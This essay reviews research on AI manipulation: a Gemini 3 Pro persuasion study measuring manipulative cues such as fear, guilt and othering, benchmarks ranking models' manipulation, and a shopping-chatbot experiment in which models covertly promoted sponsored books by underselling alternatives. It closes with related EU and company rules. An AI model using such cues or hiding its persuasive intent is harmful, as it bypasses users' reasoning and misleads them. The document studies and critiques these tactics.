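Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from *efficacy*, how often people change their beliefs or actions after talking to it. Propensity concerns *process harm*, the wrong of trying to bypass someone's reasoning, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Efficacy is a proxy for *outcome harm*, the damage done if the attempt succeeds.

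To measure propensity, they looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger
- "othering and maligning", which means blaming or running down another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The cues come from a taxonomy that Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues published in 2024. It sorts AI persuasion by mechanism: building trust and rapport, seeming human, personalising, deceiving, using manipulative strategies, and altering the choices on offer. It was meant to let developers work on the model features behind each mechanism instead of waiting to see which harms followed. Classifying by mechanism also shows why a technique's name isn't enough to tell whether it is manipulative. Muir's participants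 mostly classed mentioning scarcity as persuasion rather than manipulation, whereas DeepMind's list covers only *false* scarcity.

The team ran nine experiments, one each on policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. In the policy experiments, people rated their support for a proposal such as police use of live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

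About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal of promoting one option. In one version, the researchers gave the model only this goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In the other, they told it to use manipulative cues.

The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its responses when told to, and in 8.8% when given only the goal of persuading. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues. When the model had no side to promote and helped a simulated person decide, the rate was 1.9%, so a persuasive goal alone may be enough to produce some manipulation.

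The counts come from an AI judge and cover only the policy conversations. The judge was right on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a harder, borderline set. Experts barely agreed with it on a small sample of hard cases (an alpha of 0.15). The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the judge's errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 30.3% to 8.8%.

Efficacy looks quite different. These percentages come from the study's counts of participants:

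| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened their preference | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
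| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened their preference | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

"Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposing side.

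Telling the model to manipulate made a detectable difference to three of the 12 outcomes, all of them beliefs or preferences, but to none of the six actions. In the policy experiments, the only ones in which manipulative cues were counted, the model used these cues more than three times as often when told to manipulate, but the results were almost the same. One likely reason is that both versions also gave ordinary arguments, and about 70% of the responses from the model told to manipulate contained no cues.

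The efficacy figures can show that a model is influential, but not that it is manipulative. Someone who moved their money because they understood the two funds better after asking questions counts the same as someone who moved it because the model frightened them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call the measure "persuasive efficacy."

The subjects are also hard to rank because the AI was compared with cards. It did best in finance and worst in health, but the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. People also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of its safety training.

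Indian participants differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to act in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pool the AI groups with the people who only read cards, so they don't show that AI affected the populations differently.

### Which cues went with change, and what the petition measured

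Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs and actions changed more in conversations that contained a particular cue. They later corrected a data-filtering error in this analysis. In the corrected version, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and actions, while othering and casting doubt on the user's surroundings were associated with more change in beliefs.

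These results don't establish that guilt fails or that blaming outsiders works. The model may have used guilt with people who were already resisting, as persuaders may have done in the charity conversations. The researchers also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links could be due to chance.

After the conversation, the researchers offered each person a petition that matched the view the person had just given, so someone who still disagreed with the AI would get a petition against the AI's position. Yet the study's list of outcomes describes this measure as signing a petition in line with the AI's goal.

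If the researchers counted only those signatures, a change of belief alone would raise the total, because only people who ended up on the AI's side would see the petition being counted. For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose everyone who started neutral or on the promoted side finished on it. Then about 77% of the people who talked to the manipulative version finished on that side, and 52% of those signed. Among people who read cards, about 69% finished on that side, and 49% of those signed. Changed minds would account for about four of the nearly seven extra signatures per hundred people, and a greater readiness to act would account for the rest.

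If they counted every signature, the result shows only that talking to the AI made people more willing to sign something, possibly against its advice. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every participant the chance to sign the petition they had discussed, whatever they thought of it after the conversation.

### Does a manipulative model manipulate everywhere?

Propensity is harder for developers to use because a model's score on one task may not predict its behaviour on others. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings, from negotiations to agents carrying out work, and ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each setting. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank in another.

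Manipulation depended most on instructions and binding incentives when models could gain by misrepresenting what they would do later, and on the difficulty of the task when they could gain by misrepresenting a fact.

*CogManip* (2026) scores 13 models on 15 manipulative strategies over 1,000 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest. More capable models tended to score higher, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, which suggests that training can keep a capable model from manipulating. Zaman and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the same ranking in a different set of scenarios.

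DeepMind's eight cues don't include authority, but cues based on authority had the strongest and longest-lasting effect in *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), an experiment with 120 people.

### A shopping assistant that undersells the alternatives

Advertising gives companies a commercial motive to build persuasive chatbots. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, researchers at Princeton asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books people saw and secretly marked them as "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models.

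| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

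The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Chatting itself made little difference, since the neutral chatbot did about as well as the search page. Sales of sponsored books rose because the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was small enough to be chance.

Sales of sponsored books were about 20 points lower when the chatbot hid its intent than when it promoted them openly, but still far higher than with the neutral version. Only 14.6% of users noticed any bias when the intent was hidden, compared with 22.3% when the promotion was open. Most of those who noticed could name the sponsored books, so the difficulty was noticing the bias.

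The researchers labelled every book description with 11 codes. Six are ways of promoting a book:

- glowing language
- popularity with other readers
- a link to the shopper's own tastes
- impressive claims that the catalogue can't confirm
- outright false claims
- presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality

The other five codes cover ways to make a book less appealing: warnings and caveats, a flat description, an unfavourable comparison, negative claims that can't be confirmed from the catalogue, and negative claims that are false. Two people who tested the codes on 75 descriptions agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.87. Three AI models then labelled the full set, and a code counted only if all three assigned it.

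In the openly promoting version, glowing language was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others, and links to the shopper's tastes were 65 points more common. For books without a sponsor, caveats were 55 points more common and flat descriptions were 42 points more common. Outright false praise was rare.

Putting down the alternatives was most closely linked to what people chose. When caveats were used only for unsponsored books, rather than equally for both kinds, people were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for personal recommendations. As with the cues in DeepMind's study, these links may not be causal.

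This kind of influence is hard for a shopper to notice. Anyone can recognise gushing praise, but a dull description of a good book just makes the book seem dull. This influence is also hard to capture in a taxonomy that labels only what the persuader says in favour of something.

The labelled version is a good test of the definitions. Its users knew which books it would promote, so on the hidden-influence view it looks close to ordinary advertising, unless the caveats themselves count as hidden. But the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so quality couldn't explain why the chatbot found fault with the rest. Its descriptions count against it on Noggle's standards, because they gave shoppers a distorted picture, and on Klenk's, because the chatbot chose them for a reason unrelated to the books' merits.

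How much harm it did is less clear. After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no detectable difference between versions. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. That seems too strong, since most people in every group took the dollar, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. When people learned which books the researchers had promoted, about 5% of those who had used a persuasive chatbot switched from the book to the dollar. Switching was just as common among those who had seen the labels.

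### Belief and action in the rules

European law on AI manipulation focuses on behaviour. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, it must also cause significant harm or be likely to. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

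This ban would therefore cover a chatbot that convinced a million people of a conspiracy theory only if it also distorted, or was meant to distort, what they decided to do. The ban probably wouldn't cover the shopping assistant either, because buying the wrong novel is unlikely to count as significant harm, and the Act's preamble exempts ordinary advertising that complies with other laws. Consumer law is a more likely remedy, since it already requires online shops in the EU to disclose paid placements in their search results.

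The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four large-scale risks that companies should assess in their most advanced models. It covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour. But it focuses on manipulation aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, so the manipulation of one lonely user of a companion app would not be its main focus.

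Company rules differ in the same way. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs *and* behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. This rule is about efficacy, and DeepMind used the methods of Akbulut and colleagues to assess Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies, including its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, models should not steer users to pursue the models' own agenda, and selective emphasis is listed as one form of steering.

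Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also regulates the process of persuasion. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency, and allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only where they are accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign, so a model can apply the hidden-influence test to its own replies.

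Rules about process can cover a manipulative message that failed, or one that produced a false belief but no action. However, they depend on someone recognising manipulation in a transcript, and experts disagree about borderline cases. Rules about outcomes avoid that disagreement but require proof that the AI changed what someone did. The shopping experiment shows that far more people choose a sponsored book when a chatbot pushes it, but it can't identify which of them would otherwise have chosen differently. Article 5 covers groups as well as individuals, so evidence of an effect across a group might still be enough.
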